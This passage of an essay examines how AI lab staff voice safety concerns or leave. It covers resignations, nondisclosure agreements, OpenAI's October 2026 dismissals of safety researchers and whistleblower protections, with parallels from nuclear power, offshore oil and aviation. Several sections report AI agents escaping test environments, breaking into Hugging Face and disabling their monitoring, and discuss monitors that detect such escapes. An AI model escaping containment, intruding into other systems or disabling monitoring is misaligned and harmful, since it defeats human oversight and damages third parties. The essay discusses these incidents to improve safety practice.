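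Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, whose service stayed poor despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries. The national treasury could cover the lost income, but the railways no longer heard from the people who would have complained most. A lab can lose its most worried staff to a rival in the same way, and if investors keep funding it, it may not feel the loss.

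Resigning from a lab protects nobody from an AI catastrophe, whereas a customer who gives up on the railway no longer suffers from its late trains. Hirschman noticed that when an organization's failures harm everyone, including those who leave, people may stay because they feel more needed inside as things get worse. He had in mind American officials who stayed in government during the Vietnam War, and he was wary of their reasoning. Colleagues can come to expect and discount the objections of a doubter who stays. President Johnson is said to have greeted his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Labs may similarly discount the objections of a researcher who raises them at every launch review.

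### Who speaks up

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they recorded more. The highest error rate was about ten times the lowest. Edmondson suspected that nurses in the well-led units were more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, then studied how openly people in each unit discussed mistakes. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors.

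Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knows how many errors went unrecorded. But the study is a good reason not to judge a lab by how many concerns its staff raise, because a low number could mean either that little is wrong or that people are afraid to speak up.

People who identify strongly with a group might speak up for its good or keep quiet to protect it. In *Employee Silence on Critical Work Issues* (2008), a study of about 600 nurses, Subrahmaniam Tangirala and Rangaraj Ramanujam found that those who identified more with their workgroup, or felt more committed to their profession, were less likely to withhold concerns. Both links were stronger in groups that thought management made decisions fairly. So devotion to a lab may do little for safety if staff don't expect management to decide fairly.

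*Exploring Nonlinearity in Employee Voice* (2008) found that nurses spoke up most when they had either very little control over their work or a great deal. Presumably, those with little control were dissatisfied enough to complain, and those with a lot expected to be heard. If labs are similar, the quietest people may be those with moderate control, such as an engineer who has a good project but could still have it taken away.

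### Why a lone objector may comply

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a reason for silence other than fear or loyalty. If a company dismisses or sidelines anyone who refuses to take part in something dangerous, and then finds a replacement who will, the dangerous thing happens anyway. Unless employees can coordinate with each other and with their potential replacements, each has reason to comply even if all of them are opposed.

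For example, a company might need a team of ten for a risky training run and be able to replace up to five of them in time. One engineer's refusal then changes the outcome only if exactly five of the other nine also refuse. The probability of that is 1.7% if each of the others has a 20% chance of refusing, and 25% if each has a 50% chance. The engineer's refusal is about 15 times as likely to matter in the second case, although the engineer's own beliefs and the danger are the same. Knowing what colleagues think is therefore very useful to a potential objector, and a company that discourages employees from discussing their views makes refusal look pointless.

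Kovařík advises people not to comply with things they oppose. Replacing someone takes time, and the replacement is probably less skilled, or the company would have hired that person first. Few people can do some of the jobs at a frontier lab, so the delay and loss of skill there could be large.

OpenAI's staff have shown that they can act together. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned and the directors resigned. He was back within five days. Fortune (2024) describes the three people who lost their board seats as the ones focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Signing carried unusually little personal risk, because Microsoft had offered everyone a job and employees could see that nearly all their colleagues had signed. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of shares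 that Altman's removal had jeopardized. Employees demanding that a profitable model be delayed would have none of these advantages.

In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. That summer, several of them told *Time* they had received no meaningful response.

### The departures from OpenAI

The most consequential exit so far led to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, and several colleagues left around the same time. 10News reports that the founders cited concerns about governance. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. By leaving as a group, they avoided the problems a lone objector faces,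 but OpenAI lost several of its most senior critics at once.

Jan Leike tried speaking up before he left OpenAI in May 2024. He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly that it is hard to make a new technology safe for the first time, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). By August, around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left in a matter of months, Fortune (2024) reported. John Schulman, another co-founder, followed Leike to Anthropic that month.

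Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in spring 2024, suspected that many of the others who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. He told Fortune there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left later that year, warned in a post reported by Fortune (2025) that the race between labs was a very risky gamble. He thought even a lab that wanted to be responsible would be pressured by others that cut corners. If he is right, moving to another lab does not solve the problem.

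David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as people who "work hard, and try to make good choices". But he thought the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" it needed as it hurried from launch to launch, and he wanted labs to run more like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Robinson's account fits the idea that conscientious people can work for a careless organization, though it is again the judgment of someone who chose to leave.

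Not every departure is a protest. Twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by late summer, according to a Business Insider count cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. One had a chronic illness and another wanted to start something new. Researchers who are not particularly concerned about safety can also feel ignored. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more staff and computing power, according to people close to him quoted in Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Safety researchers who complain about a lack of resources may be facing the same competition for computing power as other researchers.

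### Agreements that bought silence

For years outsiders heard little from people who left OpenAI, partly because speaking out could cost them a lot of money. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing it and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

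Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI said it would not take shares from people who refused to sign, and released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it.

A threat like this deters criticism even if no one carries it out. It also distorts the evidence, since former employees who signed could praise the company but not criticize it. Outsiders' impressions from before May 2024 that former employees were content therefore deserve little weight.

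That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They asked labs to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for giving few details of what the company had done wrong. That is a fair criticism, though confidentiality agreements would keep the signatories from giving those details.

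Leaving can also free people to speak up elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that in 2025 former OpenAI employees and other experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI completed a modified restructuring that October, after negotiating with both attorneys general.

### Exits from the other labs

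Similar resignations have occurred at Anthropic, despite its reputation for caution. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026 with a public letter saying, "The world is in peril." He also wrote that it was hard to let values truly govern actions, according to 10News.

Jacob Coxon's resignation that September had a much larger effect. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had helped make the models more capable, and was not one of the safety staff whom colleagues might expect to worry. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and caring more about beating competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed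 with him.

Politicians responded within days. One House Democrat told Solender (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026) that Congress should "act with urgency". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite sides of the debate to support the same legislation. The speaker of New York's city council invited him to a hearing on 5 October with representatives of the big AI companies, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). An internal memo probably would not have achieved any of this. But Coxon spoke weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments, so people were ready to listen.

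Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. Few others have left Google DeepMind with a public warning. This may be because its staff are more content, but some of its British researchers also have contracts that stop them from joining a competitor for up to a year. The usual alternative to staying is a similar job at a lab they trust more, and these contracts make that less attractive.

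Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, most without publicly criticizing the company. One of them, Igor Babuschkin, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that supports AI safety research. Outsiders know of no comparable resignation over catastrophic risk at Meta or DeepSeek, possibly because few people there worry about it.

### What retention figures can show

Resignation letters come from a handful of people, so data on the whole workforce would be more useful. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, published figures in its *State of Talent Report 2025* in May of that year. The last column below converts them to a constant yearly rate of leaving.

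| Lab | Staff still there two years after being hired | Implied share leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to do the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. OpenAI was perhaps three times as large as Anthropic then, so if engineers at both companies had been equally likely to switch, three times as many would have gone from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Size could therefore explain some of the imbalance, but probably not all of it.

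The figures suggest that Anthropic was the more attractive employer in 2025, but they don't show whether safety was the reason. Its shares were also rising quickly, and engineers liked its models. High retention isn't necessarily a sign of a good safety culture either, because employees with serious doubts may stay until they can sell valuable shares. To learn about safety culture from turnover, we would need to know whether worried employees leave faster than others, which no public dataset records.

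### The dismissals of October 2026

Some employees leave because they are dismissed. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's escaped AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in independently. Wang was a programme manager.

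OpenAI and the three researchers agree on very little. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

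OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. The researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to limit outside auditors. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies abandoning its safety commitment.

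A letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats on 29 October added some detail. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The disappearing messages don't settle whether they did, because people use the setting for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and it deletes evidence that might have cleared the researchers.

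OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or why the offence deserved dismissal. The lawmakers asked for answers to those questions by 13 November. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for its silence, such as the researchers' privacy or a possible lawsuit. But vagueness makes a dismissal more frightening to colleagues. Wang told remaining staff that "you could be next". Staff who don't know exactly which rule the three broke can't tell what they may still discuss with auditors, so the prudent course is to say as little as possible to outsiders.

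Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers' letter also says that two employees unsuccessfully warned executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours in advance. A company that builds a monitor after an incident knows what to look for, so the same monitor might have done worse at the time. Even so, the result suggests that the better monitoring the two employees wanted would have been useful.

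### Do labs dismiss people for worrying?

Before any of the 2026 dismissals, the OpenAI employee leogao wrote in a comment under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that people at the company "don't really get fired" for caring about extinction risk. leogao said the few incidents were hard to interpret and their rate was not far from what one would expect by chance, and that most worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy and chosen to go.

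The exception leogao named was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. The Decoder reported that the company accused him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information. By Aschenbrenner's account, which thezvi summarizes in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about poor security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says the company reprimanded him for this and then looked for a reason to dismiss him. leogao called the circumstances complicated and said others had acted on similar beliefs without losing their jobs.

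OpenAI dismissed another safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in early 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report mentioned by Tech Brew (2026). She had opposed the company's plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". In the same week, a researcher resigned over the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Both disputes concerned commercial decisions and ordinary harms to users, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI treats warnings of catastrophe.

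That makes six known dismissals in about two and a half years of people who worked or had worked on safety. OpenAI employed about 200 safety staff in 2026. If it dismissed 1% of them each year for ordinary misconduct, we would expect about five cases over the same period, so the total alone doesn't refute leogao's view. But the three dismissals in October are harder to attribute to chance, because they happened together and involved people who dealt with outside safety researchers. leogao's view therefore needs at least a qualification. OpenAI may tolerate employees who worry about AI, even loudly, but react severely when it thinks they have taken the discussion outside the company.

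### What policies and laws protect

OpenAI also distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets in a summary of its rules (OpenAI, 2026). The company has had an anonymous line for raising concerns since April 2024. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, and counts isolating people or reducing their responsibilities as retaliation. Employees may also report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first.

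But METR and Redwood Research are not public authorities. The policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and using non-approved communication channels as misconduct. An employee who discussed a safety problem with an outside researcher over a private app could therefore believe the policy protected them while the company considered them to have violated it.

Under the policy, OpenAI also handles concerns about AI less formally than ordinary misconduct. For misconduct, investigators gather documents, interview people and decide whether somebody broke a rule. When an employee escalates a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information. The team can pass the matter to senior leaders, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, but under the policy this is not a formal investigation. This is understandable because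 often nobody is at fault in a disagreement about risk, but an employee who thinks the right people made the wrong decision may be told only that the right people made it. The two employees who warned about monitoring, for instance, had apparently already reached executives.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders, called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. Anthropic had published a policy limited to breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none as of January 2026. OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy's gaps include the lack of an appeal process and of a direct route to the board's safety committee. It is also unclear whether an employee could enforce the policy's promises in court.

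AIWI warns that reporting internally may be riskier than it looks, citing research in which more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases involved internal whistleblowers. But if more than 90% of all whistleblowers start by telling their employer, which is quite likely, the figure would be the same even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. A better reason for caution is the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *Digital Realty* that employees who report only internally are not protected from retaliation by the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law for financial whistleblowers.

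Most whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, but building a very dangerous AI system may be legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks if they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. AIWI found no promise of monthly updates in OpenAI's policy.

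The California law would give the most protection to someone in a job like Korbak's and the least to a pre-training researcher like Coxon, who may not count as responsible for managing risk. It also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or nonprofits. Staff in the European Union may have broader rights, so an engineer in Dublin might be able to say something publicly that would be much riskier for a colleague in San Francisco. According to the appendix to OpenAI's policy, European law can protect someone who goes public if earlier reports got no appropriate response in time, or if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

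A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more AI workers, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI wrote. Even good laws usually help by compensating people after they have lost their jobs and often their unsold shares. They do little for the people leogao described, who keep their jobs and feel that nobody is listening.

### What an exit does to two labs

When a worried employee moves to a more cautious lab, one lab loses a potential objector and the other gains one. These effects need not cancel out. Suppose each worried employee has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting a particular danger. A lab with ten such people has a 65% chance that at least one reports it, and a lab with thirty has a 96% chance. If five people move from the first lab to the second, the chance falls to 41% at the first and rises to only 97% at the second, so by this measure, gathering worried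 people in one place makes the world less safe.

The calculation assumes that the first lab acts on reports. If it ignores them, the five prevented nothing by staying, and they may do useful research at the second lab. They would also stop lending their reputation to a lab they distrust. Leike seems to have judged his position this way, since he left after arguing for some time and took up nearly the same work at Anthropic. Someone whose objections still change decisions has a much stronger reason to stay.

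Founding a new lab has larger effects, both good and bad. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within the next eight months. They might have done so anyway, but Anthropic's example probably helped, and its founders could hardly have set that example from inside OpenAI. The founders also created one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, and five years later Coxon complained that the two companies were racing each other.

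Employees who leave publicly can still improve a lab by alerting regulators, customers and potential recruits. Their departure is most useful when they can say what they asked for and who refused, as the two employees who warned about monitoring could. It also gives remaining staff some idea of how many colleagues share their doubts, which makes it easier for them to act together. But if the company replaces those who leave with less worried people, who then interview the next applicants, later objectors will have fewer allies.

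## How other high-risk industries changed their staff's self-image

A lab that keeps losing its worried employees could try to change how the remaining staff see their work. American nuclear power companies, an oil company and the airlines have all done something similar. In each case, the staff's self-image got in the way of safety and then changed, at least partly. Official inquiries, interviews and surveys describe these changes quite well, but they provide much less evidence on whether the changes prevented accidents.

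### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Most American companies that built reactors in the 1960s and 1970s had made electricity from coal for decades. Many of their executives saw a reactor as another way to boil water and ran it much like a coal plant, where it can make sense to keep a machine running until it breaks.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island to investigate. It is usually called the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny.

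The commission concluded that the fundamental problems were "people-related". The equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not made it worse. Witnesses kept using the word "mindset", and one official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, used it five times in ten minutes. Years of operation without known harm to the public had turned the belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction. People also equated safety with meeting the regulations, which were so complex that complying took immense effort.

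This mindset shaped what engineers analysed. Regulators and companies had asked what the worst possible equipment failure would be, so engineers had studied in detail what would happen if a huge pipe burst. They paid much less attention to combinations of small faults, which are more common and develop slowly enough for the outcome to depend on the operators. The operators' training did little to help them understand the plant. In an account published by MIT Technology Review, Kemeny recalled that one man responsible for training had barred engineers from teaching operators because engineers "can't talk so that people can understand them".

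The Kemeny Commission wanted every company to have a separate safety group reporting to senior management. It also wanted the industry to set its own standards and have independent evaluators check them. On hiring, it recommended paying enough to attract highly qualified senior operators and supervisors. The commission was more worried about competence than about the devotion that low pay may select for.

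The nuclear industry was already setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do the checking. Its first head, Dennis Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Many of its staff had also served in the nuclear navy, whose officers Admiral Rickover had interviewed personally. They brought the idea that running a reactor is a profession with its own exacting standards.

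Hiring from the navy was not enough by itself. All four operators on duty when the Three Mile Island accident began were navy veterans. They had learned never to let the tank that controls a reactor's pressure fill completely with water, and partly because of this rule, they cut the emergency water supply. Unlike the operators, the navy veterans at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had the job of changing how whole companies worked.

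INPO relied heavily on embarrassment. Its teams, which included experienced people from other companies, spent about two weeks at a plant watching staff work, then graded the plant. INPO kept the grades from the public but revealed them to the chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive with a bad grade had to face colleagues who knew that his mistake could close their reactors too. The industry's joint insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums.

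Peer pressure had little effect on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the regulator closed it. INPO had criticized the plant for years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and this pressure soon forced out the company's two top executives.

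A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, so greater care did not reduce output.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives INPO much of the credit and calls its method "communitarian regulation". The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasizes outsiders more, describing local activists who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants, some of whom later became regulators. The NRC also made companies improve their control rooms, train operators on simulators and have an engineer available on every shift. All this happened across the industry at about the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how much the new self-image contributed.

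The improvement did not remove the old danger either. In its own 1979 report, quoted in Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the NRC admitted that the accident had not ended the belief that accidents were impossible, and that its effects "will fade with time". In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, so only a thin inner lining held back the coolant. The plant's owner had persuaded the NRC to let it delay the inspection.

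### Admitting weakness on an oil platform

Oil workers in the Gulf of Mexico used to take pride in never needing help. In NPR's *How Learning To Be Vulnerable Can Make Life Safer* (2016), Tommy Chreene, who started on the rigs at 15, recalled that after he watched a colleague die in an accident, the crew had 15 minutes to mourn before going back to work. Lee (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes a manager who remembered foremen as "a pack of lions", led by whoever could shout down and intimidate the rest.

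In 1997 Shell began building Ursa, a platform 48 storeys high in much deeper water than its crews were used to. Rick Fox, who was in charge, hired Claire Nuer, a leadership consultant who told him his real problem was fear. Over the next year and a half, more than a hundred workers came to New Orleans for sessions that ran from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. They told each other their life stories and asked what others would change about them. Some thought this had nothing to do with oil. Chreene, one of the workers, wept as he described his son's terminal illness, and nobody mocked him.

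Robin Ely of Harvard and Debra Meyerson of Stanford later studied two platforms in the Gulf. They interviewed workers over 19 months, and a team member worked there for a month as a beginner. According to Harvard Magazine's *Manhood Reconsidered* (2007), Ely was so surprised on her first visit that she phoned Meyerson to ask where the masculinity was. When a man on a bumpy helicopter ride said he didn't feel safe, the others took him seriously and tried to fix the problem.

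Ely and Meyerson attribute the change mainly to everyday practices. The company taught every worker how to shut the platform down and told them to do it if safety required. It stopped promoting overly aggressive men because they discouraged others from speaking up. One platform had a "Millionaire Club" for workers whose mistakes had cost the company a million dollars. *How male oil rig staff learned to lose their machismo* (Jarrett, 2010) explains that this was a joke about a club for successful salespeople at IBM, and members were not ashamed to belong. In *Unmasking Manly Men*, Ely and Meyerson describe the effect on the men's identity as unintended. The company had set out to make work safer and more effective, and the men stopped trying to prove how tough they were because toughness no longer got them anything.

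The description of the new culture is convincing because a researcher worked alongside the men. The description of the old culture is weaker because Ely first visited in 2001, after the change, and she and Meyerson had to rely on the memories of men who had stayed and mostly approved of the change.

The story is usually told with an 84% fall in accidents. That figure covers all of Shell, not just the two platforms, and Ely told NPR only that the new openness "helped contribute" to the fall. The figure covers 15 years, according to Lowery's *The Standard-Bearer of Workplace Safety* (2017). Ely and Meyerson published it in 2008, so the period must have started by 1993, about four years before the Ursa sessions.

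Other companies were also becoming safer. In *Industry standards result in improved offshore safety*, Velez, a Shell manager, reports government figures for the whole American offshore industry, and Lowery gives a figure for ExxonMobil. The last column below shows each fall as a constant yearly rate.

| Group | Measure | Fall | Period | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Accident rate | 84% | 15 years | 12% |
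| ExxonMobil | Injuries causing lost time | Over 80% | 17 years | At least 9% |
| US offshore industry | Recordable injuries and illnesses | Almost 49% | 1996–2001 | 13% |
| US offshore industry | Cases causing lost workdays | Almost 66% | 1996–2001 | 19% |

Shell's accident rate does not seem to have fallen unusually fast, though the comparison is rough because the measures and periods differ and the industry figures include Shell. ExxonMobil credits a management system that applies the same safety procedures everywhere. Velez credits updated standards, better training and machines that let workers stay away from danger. So although the oil platform study is good evidence that a company can change a tough workforce's self-image, it is a poor guide to how many accidents this prevents.

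Injury counts can also fall because workers stop reporting injuries. Collinson (1999), in *Surviving the Rigs*, found that workers on North Sea installations held back accident reports when the company was assessing their safety performance. A culture in which people admit mistakes should increase reporting, so a fall in recorded accidents on Ely and Meyerson's two platforms would be stronger evidence of improved safety than most such falls, but the published figure is for the whole company.

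Even an accurate injury count is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The head of the American workplace safety agency, quoted in ISHN's *OSHA chief frankly doesn't believe BLS injury data*, said the Deepwater Horizon rig was receiving a plaque for seven years without a lost-time injury on the day in April 2010 when it exploded, killing 11 people. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) distinguishes system safety, which is about preventing such disasters, from protecting workers against everyday injuries. At an AI lab, a fall in the number of offensive chatbot answers would be equally weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

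### From lone captain to team leader

Early pilots flew alone in open cockpits, and the public admired them for their independence and nerve. Helmreich and Foushee, in *Crew Resource Management*, suggest that flying attracted people with these traits and that airlines tended to select them, which fits Schneider's cycle. When airliners became complicated enough to need a copilot, airlines treated the copilot as a backup. Under one major airline's 1952 guidelines for testing captains, the copilot was not supposed to correct the captain's errors.

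By the 1970s, aircraft engines and airframes rarely failed, and most accidents involved crew error. In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators blamed the captain for not responding to his crew's remarks about fuel, and the flight engineer for not being assertive enough.

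*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes how NASA held a workshop in 1979 on what it called cockpit resource management, and how United Airlines began the first comprehensive course in the United States two years later. Pilots examined their own management styles and played games such as deciding which supplies to take after a crash on the moon. Some pilots denounced the courses as "charm school".

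Airlines then moved the training closer to the job. Crews practised in full flight simulators, where they could make mistakes without risking their careers. Cabin crew and mechanics joined the courses, and "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management". Some airlines wrote the desired behaviour into their checklists. By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues wanted instructors to present the training as a way to manage error. If everyone makes mistakes, a captain who accepts a correction from a junior colleague is doing the job well, not losing face. The captain stays in command but earns respect by getting the best out of the crew.

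*Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* combined 16 studies and found that the training had large effects on pilots' attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. *Team Training In The Skies* reviewed 58 published accounts of the training but could not determine its effect on safety.

Airliners crash so rarely that a decade without a crash is weak evidence that an airline's training works, even when the training is excellent. An airline that would average one fatal accident every ten years has a 37% chance of having none in a given decade. If training halved its risk, the chance would rise to 61%.

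Individual flights offer some support. In July 1989 an engine on a United airliner broke apart and destroyed the aircraft's hydraulic controls. The captain, Al Haynes, accepted help from an instructor who was on board as a passenger, and they used the remaining engines to steer to a crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived, and Haynes gave much of the credit to the training.

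According to Helmreich and colleagues, every airline had a few pilots who rejected what the training taught, and remedial courses did little for them. Their colleagues knew who they were. Acceptance among other pilots slipped over the years, even with refresher courses, perhaps because managers and examiners did not reinforce the training. Courses bought from another airline also worked less well than those designed for an airline's own culture. So a lab could probably train most of its staff to welcome correction, but it would still need to avoid hiring, or at least promoting, people who never will.

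*Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) compared the attitudes of more than 30,000 airline crew members with those of about 1,000 hospital staff. Seventy percent of senior surgeons said they could perform effectively at critical times even when tired, compared with 26% of pilots. Only 55% of the surgeons rejected the idea that senior people should be closed to input from juniors, compared with 97% of the pilots. A third of intensive care staff did not acknowledge that they made errors.

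Crew training may not explain the gap, because pilots and surgeons also differ in other ways. Laws limit how long pilots may fly, and pilots who make a fatal mistake usually die with their passengers. The survey also recorded only what people said and did not link their answers to actual errors, as AHRQ PSNet's *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* points out. Pilots had also kept some of their old pride. In Helmreich and colleagues' surveys, most still believed that their decisions were as good in an emergency as on a normal flight.

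Surgeons rated teamwork in the operating theatre highly, while nurses and junior anaesthetists working beside them rated it much lower. Similarly, a research director who thinks that everyone in the lab feels free to object may be the last to learn that some people don't.

### What AI labs could copy

Managers changed what staff did each day and what they were rewarded for, and the new self-image developed at the same time or afterwards. Appeals to be more careful played a fairly small part. Shell's workers learned to shut down a platform, and pilots practised speaking up in a simulator. A lab could similarly rehearse what a junior engineer should do if they discover, an hour before a launch, that a model has disabled its monitoring. This would cost most labs less than recruiting a different kind of engineer.

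Ely was doubtful at first about taking the method into offices. She told Harvard Magazine in 2007 that oil workers live on the platform for two weeks at a time, which makes them a captive audience, and that "not losing legs" had meant a lot to them. By 2010 she and Meyerson were more hopeful and wrote that if men could stop proving their masculinity on an oil platform, they should be able to stop anywhere. Her earlier doubt seems more relevant to an AI lab, where engineers don't risk serious injury at work and may never meet anyone the model has harmed.

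Labs also lack the record of accidents that older industries could learn from. Aviation instructors can play a class the last half hour of a real cockpit recording, and the Kemeny Commission wanted nuclear plants to pool their operating experience. Labs could build a similar record from near misses, as some companies in older industries do. Devon Energy, an oil company, investigates close calls as thoroughly as injuries, according to Lowery. American Airlines received almost 6,000 reports in two years through a confidential scheme that let pilots describe their own errors without risking punishment. AI models have escaped from test environments often enough for labs to start such a record, but staff will contribute only if they trust that they won't be punished. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 probably weakened that trust, whatever the reasons for it.

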